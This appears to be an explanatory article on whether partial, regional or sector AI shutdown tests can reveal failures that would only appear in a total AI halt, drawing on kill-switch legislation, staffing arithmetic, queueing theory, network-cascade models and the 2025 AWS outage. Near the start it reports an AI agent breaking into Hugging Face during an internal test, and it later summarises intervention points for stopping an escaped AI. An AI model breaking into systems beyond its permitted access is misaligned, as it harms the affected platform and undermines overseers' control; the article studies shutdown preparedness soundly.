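# Whether partial or regional AI shutdown tests can reveal failures that only appear in a total halt

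## What is a partial AI shutdown test, and what is it meant to show?

A partial AI shutdown test, or partial test, is a deliberate, temporary withdrawal of AI from some regions, sectors, providers or users while the rest keep it. For example, a hospital group might switch off its AI diagnostic and scheduling software for a weekend, or a province might go three days without any AI service. The test is meant to show whether people and organisations that normally rely on AI can do their work without it.

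Partial AI shutdown tests are a response to the worry that a government might one day want to turn AI off everywhere at once, perhaps because a widely used model has become dangerous or an attacker has corrupted it. Such a total halt would withdraw AI services from all regions and sectors at the same time. Rehearsing one in full would cause much of the disruption that the rehearsal is supposed to prevent, so partial tests are the practical substitute, though it is far from obvious how good a substitute they are.

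Partial tests differ mainly in who loses the AI. In a regional test, everyone in one place loses it, including hospitals, banks and bus companies, while neighbouring regions carry on as usual. A sector test removes AI from one line of work across the country, such as banking. A provider test turns off one company's models for all its customers while its competitors' models keep running. Organisers can also withdraw AI from a share of users, perhaps one in twenty, across all places and trades. A rolling test is a series of partial tests that moves from one part to the next or withdraws AI from a growing share of users.

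Each test design leaves different help available. In a regional test, the hospital, the ambulance service and the pharmacy all lose AI together, which is realistic, but any of them can telephone a colleague in the next province who still has it. In a sector test, no bank can rely on another bank, but the power company and the telephone network still work normally. A provider test is probably the best way to discover that two firms with apparently separate software both depend on the same model. Withdrawing AI from one user in twenty gives the cleanest comparison between people with and without it. It also causes the least strain, because nearly everyone a given user deals with still has AI.

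### Stopping the AI and coping without it

An AI shutdown raises two questions. The first is whether the AI stops, which depends on whether anyone has the technical means and legal authority to turn it off and whether the system complies. The second is whether society copes once it has stopped. A partial test addresses the second question. It assumes that the service goes off and examines what happens to the people who were using it. The answer to one question doesn't settle the other. A provider might have a flawless off switch whose use would leave pharmacies unable to fill prescriptions. A town might also manage well using paper while the model it gave up keeps running in another country.

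Legislators have taken up the first question, which gives the second some urgency. On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. Two days earlier, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test. The bill covers companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from a system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. Those companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order the company involved to use that ability.

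Little in the House bill concerns the people who use the AI. A company under an order would have to tell its users about it as far as practicable. When writing the rules, the Secretary of Homeland Security would also have to consider moving work that depends on the AI to a backup system or an earlier version, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The bill does not require anyone to rehearse a shutdown. A partial test would need the bill's milder measures, such as slowing a model down or suspending selected users, but the department could not use its emergency power to order a practice run because that power begins only once an incident has occurred.

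On November 26 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before that Congress ended in early January, Broadband Breakfast reported. A Senate bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would leave companies in control of the switch. Kennedy tried to fast-track it on September 16, but Rand Paul objected. In remarks quoted in Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul argued that AI would be throughout the economy and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into the analysis of drug prescriptions. His objection was about coping with a shutdown, though he did not put it that way. Representative Tom Kean introduced a House bill of the same name on September 24, according to McEachran's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). By December 4 some lawmakers still wanted a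 kill-switch requirement, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law. The Commerce Department had already used an export law to hold back Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for a time, by Lieu's account in Infostart's *Vészféket kaphat a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026).

The British government declined such a power. In May 2026 the MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers close data centres in an emergency. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, the amendment would also have required data-centre operators to hold regular emergency exercises. This is the nearest thing to a compulsory drill in any of these texts, although it would have had operators practise stopping the AI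 without giving their customers any practice. Lord Clement-Jones tabled a similar power in the House of Lords in September. The government rejected it on September 11, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not keep people elsewhere from developing or misusing them, as LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) reported. On October 19 the government tabled its own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the new clause as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. In November a software executive said in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* that the kill-switch proposal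 was gone.

On September 18, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered a panel of experts to draft an AI safety guide and to consider a kill switch as one option, The Indian Express (2026) reported. He had vetoed a kill-switch requirement about two years earlier.

### Proposals for rehearsed fallback

A fallback is the people, procedures and equipment that do the work when AI is unavailable. A shop has a fallback for a failed card terminal if it keeps a cash drawer and a receipt book, and someone at the till still knows how to use them. Keeping that knowledge is the hard part, because a company can list "switch to manual" in its risk register for years without anyone trying it, and meanwhile may hire people who have only ever worked with the AI.

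The most detailed proposal for rehearsing fallback concerns a single petrochemical plant, and it suggests that staff should be able to run the plant safely for 24 to 72 hours without AI. AI in such plants mostly advises by recommending settings, sorting alarms and predicting breakdowns, while older control equipment and emergency valves work independently of it. Under the proposal, managers would agree in advance on the conditions for taking the AI out of control, such as corrupted sensor data, a pressure close to its safety limit or an operator's sense that something is wrong. The operator at the console could declare the emergency without waiting for a distant AI team. Staff would then have a fixed time, say 30 minutes, to stabilize the unit by hand. The plant would record how long they took, how many errors they made and what fraction of the workforce had ever taken part in such a drill.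 When the AI came back, it would at first only advise, while staff kept running the unit and compared its recommendations with their own.

An imagined exercise illustrates the proposal. Operators have to switch off an AI that has been in place on a distillation column for about three years. They expect to steady the column within 15 to 30 minutes, but it takes considerably longer. The alarm list becomes noisy, newer staff are unsure what normal manual settings look like, and one junior operator has seen the column run without the AI only in training slides. Work between units also slows, because the AI used to coordinate the equipment upstream and downstream. These details, including the times, are invented and are not evidence, but they illustrate how removing the AI can disrupt coordination between units as well as the units themselves, even within one plant.

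A different proposal leaves some AI running. A provider that had to withdraw a dangerous model would switch its customers to an older, weaker and more trusted one, under a plan tested in advance. The backup provision in the AI Kill Switch Act rests on the same idea. This could prevent most of the disruption to society when a single model has to be withdrawn. It would not help in a total halt, because the older model would be shut down too, so a test that moves customers to an older model measures the effects of a milder event.

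Both proposals are limited to one site or one provider. As of December 2026, no account of a society-wide AI withdrawal test appears to have been published.

### Why a region is hard to isolate

If a government began with one province, closing the data centres there would leave many local users with working AI and cut off users abroad who depend on those centres. An executive writing in TechRadar points out that a company in Frankfurt may keep its application on a server in Frankfurt while the application calls a model that runs in another country, and that it may depend on identity and monitoring services in several more.

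Cutting the electricity is also a poor way to run the test. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), reports that on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events that cut them off from the grid. The paper is about stopping an AI that has escaped control, but its list of possible intervention points is also useful for planning a test. A developer or cloud provider can revoke access, a developer can shut down the model, and a data-centre operator can shut down the facility. Network companies can block the connections, but this means reaching many private firms, and one missed path is enough to spoil the result. Disconnection from the grid comes last on the list, as the least precise and costliest step. It would also cut power to lights, lifts and phone masts, so the organisers would be measuring the effects of a blackout.

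Colgan and colleagues also note that running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the sites that could serve a model are more numerous, smaller and less visible than the sites that could have produced it. A regional test therefore has to withdraw AI at the provider, in the network or at the user, and each of these leaks:

- A provider can suspend every account with an address in the province, but a branch office may work through an account that its head office holds elsewhere.
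- A network operator can block the known addresses of AI services. The block will not catch a payroll service abroad that calls a model on its own side of the border.
- Users can switch AI off themselves, if they are willing, and if they know which of their products contain it.

The last condition is hard to meet. According to TechRadar, large organisations run thousands of models, software agents and outside services, and most have limited knowledge of what these depend on. The first useful result of a partial test may well be an inventory of these systems and their dependencies.

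Even if the test blocked all AI use inside the province, the organisers would be observing a province without AI in a country that still had it. Lorries would still arrive on time because a warehouse elsewhere had AI to plan its loads, and the bank's head office would still use AI to screen payments for fraud.

### From the parts to the whole

If the government tests every province in turn and every province copes, the natural conclusion is that the country would also cope with a total halt. The value of partial tests depends on whether this inference is sound.

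In a country with two regions, North and South, one test could switch AI off in North while South keeps it, and a second could do the reverse. Neither test covers a total halt, in which both regions are off at once. With ten regions, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of on and off. Ten single-region tests cover ten of them, and normal operation covers one more. The other 1,013, including the total halt, remain unobserved.

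This does not always invalidate the test. If how each region fares does not depend on whether the other has AI, the results from North and South both carry over unchanged to a total halt. That is nearly true for some work. For example, whether a village library can lend books from a card index hardly depends on whether the next province has AI.

Coupling, in which trouble in one sector or region causes trouble in another, makes it unreliable to infer the effects of a total halt from a partial test. When a school closes for the day, some nurses stay at home with their children, and the hospital runs short of staff although nothing has gone wrong there. During a regional test, such dependences tend to help the region, because the places it depends on are working normally and may even send help. A pool of temporary staff that can rescue each region in turn may be much too small for all of them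 at once. The Indian Express gives the interconnection of power grids and financial systems as a reason to expect that an abrupt AI shutdown would disrupt daily life, and mentions that such a shutdown might also create openings for cyberattacks.

Coupling can also spread failures in a cascade, where each failure makes further ones more likely. For example, when a junction is blocked at rush hour, drivers divert into the side streets, which fill up until the queues block the next junction. The same blockage on a quiet Sunday delays only a dozen cars.

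A common cause is a single condition that disables several supposedly independent parts at once. A family that buys a second freezer in case the first breaks down will lose the food in both if the freezers share a fuse and it blows. Two hospitals might agree to take each other's patients in an emergency and use diagnostic software from different vendors, while both products call the same AI model. If a test switches off the software at only one hospital, the other can still take its patients, but a total halt, or just a failure of the shared model, would disable the software at both.

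Many of the failures that a total halt would produce are local and mundane, such as a lost password, a paper form that nobody has printed since 2024, or a clerk who has never done the calculation by hand. Partial tests find these, and fixing them helps in any kind of halt. This is a reason to run the tests and act on the failures, but it gives much less support to trusting a pass. Failures don't always carry over to a total halt either. A brokerage that loses its AI for a week may do badly only because its rivals still have theirs, and in a total halt they would all be slow together. How far a set of passes counts as evidence about a total halt depends on how much of the damage would arise inside the parts and how much in the links between them.

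## Why can every region pass alone when all together would run out of fallback staff?

Each region can pass a test alone because it can borrow staff from regions that still have AI. Fallback staff shared by several regions are a pooled reserve, and simple arithmetic is enough to work out how many regions that reserve can cover at once.

Suppose a country has ten regions. Without AI, each needs 100 extra people to do by hand what software used to do, such as checking invoices or planning delivery routes. Each region can spare 40 people for this, perhaps retired staff or office workers with the right training. If the regions freely lend these people to one another, the country has a pool of 400.

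| Regions without AI | Extra staff they need | Staff in the pool | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 400 | none |
| 4 | 400 | 400 | none |
| 5 | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| 10 (total halt) | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |

A region tested alone uses its own 40 people and borrows 60 from the other nine regions, which have 360 available. Four regions tested together need all 400 staff. The organisers could run all 385 possible tests of one to four regions and see every one pass.

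Single-region tests can't distinguish this country from one with far fewer spare staff. If each region had only 10 spare people, the pool would be 100 and every region would still pass alone, although a total halt would leave the country 900 people short. Testing the regions one after another doesn't reveal the shortage either, because the same people can travel from test to test. In the original example, a team of 70, with seven members from each region, could provide the outside help for all ten tests.

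Organisers can learn more by recording how many staff each region borrows, as well as whether it passes. Each of the ten regions borrows 60 people, so together they would be 600 short in a total halt. A sealed test, in which the region may not borrow staff, would expose the same shortage directly.

### What the example assumes

Each region passes alone only because it can borrow staff from others. If nobody could travel, every region would fail its own test by 60 people, and the organisers would discover the problem on the first day. If lending is restricted, the result can depend on which regions are tested together. Suppose the regions form a ring around a lake and each can borrow only from its two neighbours. A region tested alone can draw on 120 people and passes. Two adjacent regions need 200 people but can reach only 160, so they fail together, while two regions on opposite shores both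 pass. In a total halt, no region has anyone to spare, so the shortfall is the same however freely people can move.

The example also gives every region the same need. Suppose instead that the capital needs 370 extra people and the other nine regions need 70 each, for the same total of 1,000. The capital passes alone, and so does any group of five other regions, but the capital and one small region together need 440 people and fail. The number of regions in a test is therefore a poor guide to how demanding it is. Organisers would do better to estimate the test's share of the national need.

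Staff are also less interchangeable than the example suggests. Suppose each region needs 20 pharmacists among its 100 extra people but has only two among its 40 spare people. The country then has 20 spare pharmacists, just enough for one region. A test of two regions at once would be 20 pharmacists short, even though 220 other people in the pool would be unassigned.

### Delay under light and heavy load

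Even when there are enough staff to do the work eventually, people may wait much longer for it in a total halt than in a partial test. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why. In its simplest single-server model, customers arrive at random, one server deals with them in turn, and the time each customer takes also varies at random. The server's utilisation, ρ, is the share of the time that the server is busy. If the average service takes time S, the average time a customer spends in the system, including both the wait and the service, is:

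T = S / (1 − ρ)

At 80% utilisation, T is 5 service times. At 95% it is 20, and as utilisation approaches 100% it grows without limit.

Suppose a pharmacist without AI takes an average of six minutes to check a prescription, so she can handle ten an hour. With eight customers an hour, she is busy 80% of the time and the average visit lasts 30 minutes. If the number of customers rises by less than a fifth, to nine and a half an hour, the average visit becomes four times as long, at two hours. At eleven customers an hour she can't keep up, and the queue grows by about one person an hour for as long as the rush lasts.

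A partial test may never put a pharmacist working without AI under as much pressure as a total halt would. If a pharmacy across the regional border still has AI and takes three of her eight hourly customers, she is busy half the time and the average visit lasts 12 minutes. In a total halt, those three customers would return and the average visit would last 30 minutes. If another pharmacy then closed because it couldn't manage by hand, and this sent her an average of one and a half more customers an hour, the average visit would last two hours, ten times what an organiser relying on the test would have forecast.

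Unlike this model, most real services have several staff, which keeps waits short until the load is closer to capacity and then makes them climb more steeply. Booked appointments also shorten waits by making arrivals steadier. But delay still rises steeply near full load unless both arrivals and service times are perfectly regular. The formula also gives a long-run average, which a queue near full load can take days to reach, so an afternoon's test could miss most of the delay even if the load were realistic.

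### Reserves that several organisations count

The nearest evidence on pooled reserves comes from emergencies in which many organisations called for the same help at once. *Disaster Preparedness* (2006), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, draws on interviews with administrators at eight hospitals and six nursing or assisted-living homes that had been through the 2004 hurricanes in Florida or Katrina in Mississippi in 2005. The facilities had contracts with transport companies to evacuate their patients, but administrators in several communities said the same companies had signed contracts with other facilities nearby. This could be enough for small evacuations, but it failed when several facilities in one area had to leave at once. If one facility had run a drill alone, the vehicles would probably have been available.

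The federal backup could have drawn on the same vehicles. Officials of the National Disaster Medical System, which flies patients out of disaster areas, told GAO that if they needed ambulances or helicopters, they would hire them from private firms near the disaster. They could then have competed with state and local authorities for them.

It's unclear from the interviews how many vehicles were missing, and double booking was only part of the problem. The storms also damaged some vehicles, which an AI halt would not do, and one bus company required 24 hours' notice. Mississippi officials got extra ambulances from Texas and Alabama through a contract with a national company, but in a total halt those states would have lost their AI too.

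Organisations can double-count people as well as buses. Between 2003 and 2006, Dausey, Buehler and Lurie ran 31 exercises with health departments in 13 US states, in which officials talked through an imagined outbreak (*Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness*, 2007). Many health-care participants noted that hospitals would probably count some staff twice, particularly nurses and security officers who worked at several institutions. One participant said they had tents and beds for extra patients but "we just don't have pop-up people to staff them". Dausey and colleagues also questioned whether a state could shift staff between areas during an outbreak that affected several of them.

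The participants made these judgments in discussion, and nobody counted the duplicates. Still, they spotted the problem without shutting anything down, so organisers of an AI test could reasonably start by comparing the names on different institutions' lists. ASPR TRACIE's *Strategies for Managing a Surge in Healthcare Provider Demand*, which is US health department guidance, addresses one form of double counting by advising planners who call on reservists and the National Guard not to take people who already work full-time in clinical jobs.

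People on only one list may still not turn up. One Florida hospital's relief staff did not report for work after Hurricane Charley, its administrator told GAO. *Assessment of the effectiveness of hospital external disaster functional drills*, a pilot study of a simulated emergency at a single hospital in Saudi Arabia, found that only five doctors and seven nurses from other departments had joined the emergency areas for more serious cases an hour after the hospital activated its disaster plan. Two of the simulated patients deteriorated because of the shortage.

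### When everyone needs help at once

Travel nurses are a close real-world counterpart to the lending pool in the ten-region example. They take temporary hospital jobs, usually for 13 weeks, and can choose to work in another state. *When Nurses Travel* (Gottlieb and Zenilman, 2024) examines how these nurses responded to COVID-19. It uses a large US staffing firm's nationwide records of job postings and filled jobs from September 2018 to February 2021, focusing on the period from February 2020. To separate the effect of higher pay from nurses' reluctance to work near the virus, it compares specialties where COVID-19 increased demand, such as intensive care, with labour and delivery, where births did not surge.

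Lending nurses between states worked well while outbreaks were local. A 1% rise in the pay offered in one state attracted roughly 2% to 4% more nurses. The average distance between a nurse's home and job rose from 800 to 1,200 km when the pandemic began. In most weeks, nurses travelled further to reach states with more cases.

In the quarter of weeks with the highest national case counts, pay rose across the country, but worse local outbreaks no longer drew nurses from further away, and the pattern may have reversed. Gottlieb and Zenilman point out that moving nurses between regions cannot increase the total number of nurses when many regions are short at once.

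This evidence of a shortage is indirect, because travel distance shows where nurses went but not how many shifts hospitals failed to fill. The number of jobs the firm filled also rose in early 2021 to nearly its April 2020 peak, so it could still find many nurses. Nurses might have worked longer hours or returned from other jobs, but the study was not designed to measure either.

National organisations can run short too. A later GAO review found that on November 1, 2024, after Hurricanes Helene and Milton, the Federal Emergency Management Agency had only 4% of its incident management workforce available to deploy.

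Patients can also move to where the staff are, and then the strain appears outside the place that lost its computers. On May 1, 2021, ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, hit four hospitals in San Diego County that handled about a quarter of the region's acute inpatient discharges. Their staff went back to paper, ambulances went to other hospitals, and the disruption lasted four weeks. In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023) compared 19,857 visits to two emergency departments in a neighbouring hospital system that the attack had not infected, covering the four weeks before the attack, the four weeks during it and the four weeks after.

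| At the two neighbouring departments | Before | During | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients per day | 218.4 | 251.4 | +15.1% |
| Ambulance arrivals in four weeks | 1,741 | 2,354 | +35.2% |
| Median wait for a treatment room | 21 min | 31 min | +47.6% |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | +127.8% |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | +113.6% |

In percentage terms, waiting times rose about three times as much as patient numbers. That fits the queueing model, although the extra patients may also have been sicker, since so many came by ambulance. The departments kept up with some of their most urgent work. The time from a suspected stroke patient's arrival to a brain scan did not change significantly. The study had no comparison group of hospitals far from the attack, so seasonal illness or a run of accidents may explain part of the increase. Dameff and colleagues also had no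 data from the county's other two large hospital systems.

Monitoring only the four attacked hospitals would have missed the 360 people who gave up waiting at nearby hospitals. Diverting ambulances also depended on other hospitals still having working computers.

Lending agreements are worth having for a regional failure. Travel nurses did move towards local outbreaks, and the pool in the example fully covers any four regions. But success in a regional failure is weak evidence that the agreements would work in a national one. Brinkerhoff (2005), in *Who Will Help the Emergency Responders?*, a talk on terrorist attacks and other disasters, went too far in claiming that reliance on neighbouring fire and police departments, which he called the "fallacy of lateral reinforcement", works only when nobody needs it.

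### What could close the gap

The ten-region example may be too pessimistic, since regions might not all need their extra people at the same time. New York's openings for travel nurses peaked in the first week of April 2020 and returned to their earlier level by May 6, while outbreaks in southern states peaked in July, so a nurse could have helped in both places. In the example, the pool is large enough if no more than four regions need their 100 people at once. If each region needed them for four weeks, the pool could serve all ten in three waves over twelve weeks.

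A total halt is less likely to produce such waves, because AI would disappear everywhere on the same day. But different kinds of work may need help at different times. A hospital might need help within the hour, while a payroll office might not need it until the end of the month. This would reduce the shortage only if some of the same people could do both jobs.

Some work can also wait. Hospital administrators told GAO that they stopped elective surgery when preparing for a hurricane. In spring 2020, as hospitals cancelled operations, openings for operating-room travel nurses fell to 56% of their level early that year, while openings for intensive-care nurses rose to 339% of theirs. Cancelling work in one specialty did not remove the shortage in another.

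In the example, the regions can close the gap if each postpones the work of 60 of the 100 extra people it needs. This is more realistic for a short halt, because the postponed work accumulates. After ten days the country would have a backlog of 6,000 person-days, which would take the whole pool of 400 another 15 days to clear by hand. An office audit could probably wait that long, but patients can't go that long without dialysis.

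A total halt would also free people whose own jobs depend on AI. Someone who supervises AI-written advertising, for example, would have nothing to supervise and could answer a hospital's telephones. Closing the gap would take 60 more usable workers in every region, which means freeing 300 people in each if one in five had suitable skills.

A regional test frees some of these people too, so the organisers have to check whether the region's 40 spare staff already include them, to avoid counting them twice. A short test may understate how many would be available, because an employer might keep idle staff at their desks for three days but release them during a halt of several weeks. Organisers could ask employers in the tested region to send idle staff to fallback jobs, then count how many arrive and how many can do the work.

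## Can failures stay small in every test and still spread through the whole system?

Failures can do this in some mathematical models of connected networks. In the ten-region example, the need for staff grows steadily, so one region's borrowing is enough to estimate the total shortage. In the network models, however, damage below a certain size stays close to where it began, while slightly greater damage destroys the entire network. Tests that all stay below this threshold could end well without revealing that it exists.

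### A hole in two linked networks

*Spatially localized attacks on interdependent networks* (Berezin, Bashan and colleagues, 2013) simulates two networks laid over the same map. We can picture them as power stations and telephone exchanges. Each network starts as a square lattice, in which every node links to its four nearest neighbours. Nodes in real power grids have only about three links, so the researchers deleted some nodes at random to lower the average.

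Each power station is paired with one telephone exchange, chosen at random within a distance r. The two depend on each other, so if one fails, the other does too. A station or exchange also fails if it loses its connection to the largest surviving cluster in its own network.

The researchers then cut a circular hole in the power network and followed the damage:

1. Exchanges that relied on the missing stations fail. All of them lie inside the hole or within a distance r of its edge.
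2. Their failure cuts other exchanges off from the main telephone network, so those fail too.
3. Power stations that relied on any of these exchanges fail, including some well outside the hole.
4. The loss of these stations isolates more of the power network, which disables further exchanges, and so on until nothing else fails.

The result depends on r and on the average number of links per node. Together these put the two networks in one of three conditions:

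| Condition | With no hole | With a small hole | With a large hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Networks work | Damage stays local | Damage stays local |
| Metastable | Networks work | Damage stays local | Everything collapses |
| Unstable | Everything collapses | – | – |

Berezin and colleagues compare the metastable condition to supercooled water, which stays liquid below its freezing point until a disturbance makes it freeze. In this condition, a hole smaller than a critical radius stays almost the same size, while a larger one grows until it has destroyed both networks.

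### Why a larger country is no safer

Whether a hole grows depends on how many of the possible partners of nodes at its edge lie inside it. If the hole's radius is half of r, a node at the edge has a quarter of its possible partners inside the hole. For a very large hole, the share approaches half. A square lattice holds together only while at least about 59% of its nodes work. Around a large enough hole, the share of working nodes falls below that level across a strip wide enough for whole clusters to break away. This enlarges the hole, which then does even more damage at its edge.

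Whether a hole spreads doesn't depend on distant parts of the network, so the critical radius is the same in a network of one million nodes as in one of a hundred million, although the hole is a much smaller fraction of the bigger network. Scattered failures, however, cause a collapse only if they hit a certain fraction of all the nodes. A test that withdraws AI from one user in twenty across the country could therefore miss a danger that arises when the same number of failures occur in one city.

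Damage spreads outwards like this only if partners are a moderate distance apart. If they could be anywhere in the network, the damage would be spread too thinly to break the lattice around the hole, and if they were always in the same spot, the damage would stay inside the hole.

Vaknin, Danziger and Havlin (2017), in *Spreading of localized attacks in spatial multiplex networks*, found a critical radius in a more realistic model. Each site belongs to two networks, such as power and communications, and works only if it has a connection to the main part of both. Most links are short, but a few are long. On a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 sites, a hole with a radius of 69 sites destroyed everything. That hole covers about 15,000 of the 16 million sites, or fewer than one in a thousand. When links are short compared with the size of the network, the critical radius r_c is roughly given by:

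(r_c / R)² ≈ 1 − 2.4554 / k

Here k is the average number of links per site in each network, and R is the radius of the surrounding area where the links are mixed enough for the sites to behave like a random network. R is about nine times the typical link length. The formula does not include the size of the whole network.

In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) studied two random networks with no geography, in which every node relies on one partner in the other network. A single random network has a large connected cluster as long as its nodes average more than one link. Two networks that depend on each other need an average of about 2.4554 links.

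Interdependent networks also fail abruptly. If nodes have four links on average, removing just under 39% of the nodes at random leaves about 31% of the original nodes working, and removing slightly more leaves almost none. In a single network with the same average number of links, the largest cluster would shrink gradually and disappear only when 75% of the nodes had been removed.

Geography can also protect a network. *Spreading of localized attacks on spatial multiplex networks with a community structure* (Vaknin, Gross and colleagues, 2019) groups nodes into cities and varies the share of links that run between neighbouring cities. In a simulation with 225 cities and 40% of links between them, destroying an area about the size of one city brought down all the others. When the share of links between cities was below a critical level, the networks failed only if the destruction was on the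 scale of the whole system. Provinces that do most of their business internally might gain similar protection.

These collapses happened close to the edge of instability. In both simulations with destroyed areas, nodes averaged 2.5 links, about 2% above the minimum. The 2019 paper justifies this choice by assuming that builders would keep links near the minimum because links cost money. A real payment system or health service may have a much wider margin.

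### Passing every test below the critical size

Suppose a country is in the metastable condition, with a critical radius of 50 km. A test with a radius of 55 km would cause failures across the whole country, but tests of 10, 20 and 40 km would each disrupt only the tested area and a fringe around it. If the organisers plotted damage against size for the three smaller tests, they could see a smooth line and reasonably expect a 55 km test to be only slightly worse than the 40 km one. Repeating the 40 km test everywhere, one area at a time, would not reveal the danger, because every test would still be below the critical radius.

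The time a disruption takes to die out might give some warning. In the random-network model, cascades that eventually stop take more and more steps as the initial damage approaches the threshold. Organisers could therefore check whether disruption keeps moving between sectors for longer in each larger test, even if the final damage is still small. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020), a review of this research, describes a long plateau near the threshold, during which the working part of the network shrinks very slowly before it suddenly collapses.

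This plateau could also make a dangerous test look safe. In the model with cities, damage just above the critical size caused only a few failures at each step for a long time, mostly near the original hole, and then spread quickly to the edges. Reinforcing a few nodes during the quiet period could have stopped the cascade. If a three-day test ended during that period, restoring the AI might stop the cascade too, and the organisers would record a pass without learning what would have happened on a fourth day. Counting the early failures might help them estimate the propagation rate, although that is also difficult.

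### A region without AI is not quite a hole

A hole in these models represents services that have stopped. A region that loses its AI may keep most of its services running through its fallback, so even a large region may leave only a tiny hole if the fallback works well. The critical radius therefore does not give the largest area in which AI can safely be off.

A total halt could still make the threshold easier to reach by weakening connections everywhere. A pharmacy that can use AI to order from three wholesalers may have time to phone only one. In the 2017 formula, lowering the average number of links from 2.6 to 2.5 cuts the critical area by about two-thirds. Lowering the average by a further 2% makes the networks collapse without any hole.

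A regional test leaves the connections in the rest of the country at full strength. If a flood closed a warehouse during the test, the damage might stay local, but the same flood could start a nationwide cascade during a total halt, when connections are weaker everywhere. This seems a more serious problem for partial tests than the size of the area they shut down, because even a series of larger regional tests would not weaken connections across the whole country at once. The numbers come from an abstract model, so the effect in a real country could be much larger or smaller.

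### Overload that continues after its cause has gone

Computer systems can also have thresholds, and engineers have seen the consequences in working services. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, describe metastable failures, in which a temporary shock pushes software running across many computers into an overload that then sustains itself. They call these failures "black swan events" because they are severe and nothing in the system's past suggests they could happen.

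The retry storm is a common form. Saarland University's *Lecture 7 Dealing with Metastability* gives the example of a service that can handle 11,000 requests a second and normally receives 10,000. For three seconds, an extra 3,000 arrive each second. Users try up to three times if they get no answer.

Suppose also that users give up on each attempt after half a second, and that the service works through requests in order, including abandoned ones. A two-second surge leaves a backlog of 4,000 requests. The wait reaches about 0.36 seconds, so nobody tries again, and the spare capacity clears the backlog in four seconds. If the surge lasts three seconds, the wait passes half a second, and users start to repeat their requests while the service is still working on the old ones. Soon each of the 10,000 users arriving every second is making three attempts. That brings the load to 30,000 requests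 a second, so the service can't catch up even after the surge ends.

Engineers who tested this service with a two-second surge would see it recover almost immediately. To rule out a retry storm, they would need capacity for all 30,000 requests, three times what the service needs on an ordinary day. Charapko argues in *It Is OK to Be Metastable* that it can be reasonable to live with this vulnerability and reduce the risk in other ways, because avoiding it takes so much spare capacity. A society planning its fallback would face a similar choice, since few hospitals could keep three times the staff they normally need.

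In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched public incident reports from large and small organisations for these breakdowns. According to slides by Huang (2022), they found 21 metastable failures in more than 600 reports, most commonly lasting four to ten hours. Public reports are not a representative sample, so this count is weak evidence of how often such failures happen. The team also reproduced metastable failures in test software by changing the size and duration of the initial shock. A blog review of the paper, also titled *Metastable failures in the wild* (2023), notes that the margin between recovery and lasting failure was often thin.

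People can create the same kind of overload. Patients who can't get through to a clinic call again, and the repeated calls keep the line busy for everyone else. Brooker (2021), reviewing the paper by Bronson and colleagues, points out that people in health care and operations research have long known about such problems. But people don't follow a fixed retry rule. They may give up, visit in person or ask a neighbour, and the clinic can play a recorded message asking callers to wait until Monday.

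### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

The effects of the outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, lasted long after the initial failure ended. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to a fault in the software that maintains internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database service. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, the fault left DynamoDB's address in northern Virginia empty, so programs could no longer find the database. Engineers restored the address by 2:25 a.m.

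By then the fault had also affected the software that manages AWS's physical servers. This software holds a lease, a kind of temporary registration, on each server. It needs the database to keep the leases current, so they had gradually expired during the fault. When the database returned, the software tried to renew them across the whole fleet. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and the timeouts added new attempts to the queue, which AWS calls "congestive collapse".

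The engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m., after trying several other measures, they limited incoming work and began restarting some of the machines running the management software. The restarts cleared those machines' queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m., but a backlog of network settings then delayed connections to newly started machines.

An automatic safety measure made the outage worse. Health checks tested new machines before their network settings had arrived, so some working machines alternately failed and passed. The extra work this created overloaded the checking system, and automatic failover then removed capacity that customers needed. Engineers turned the failover off at 9:36 a.m. The disruption ended at 2:20 p.m., almost 12 hours after the original repair, though some database clusters didn't recover until the next morning. heise online's *AWS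 Outage* (2025) reported that the outage also stopped the messaging service Signal for hours.

A short interruption would probably not have exposed the problem with the leases, because fewer would have expired. AWS already tested its systems at scale, and after the outage it said it would add tests of lease recovery. An AI withdrawal test should also include the return of the AI, when every organisation may try to clear its backlog at once.

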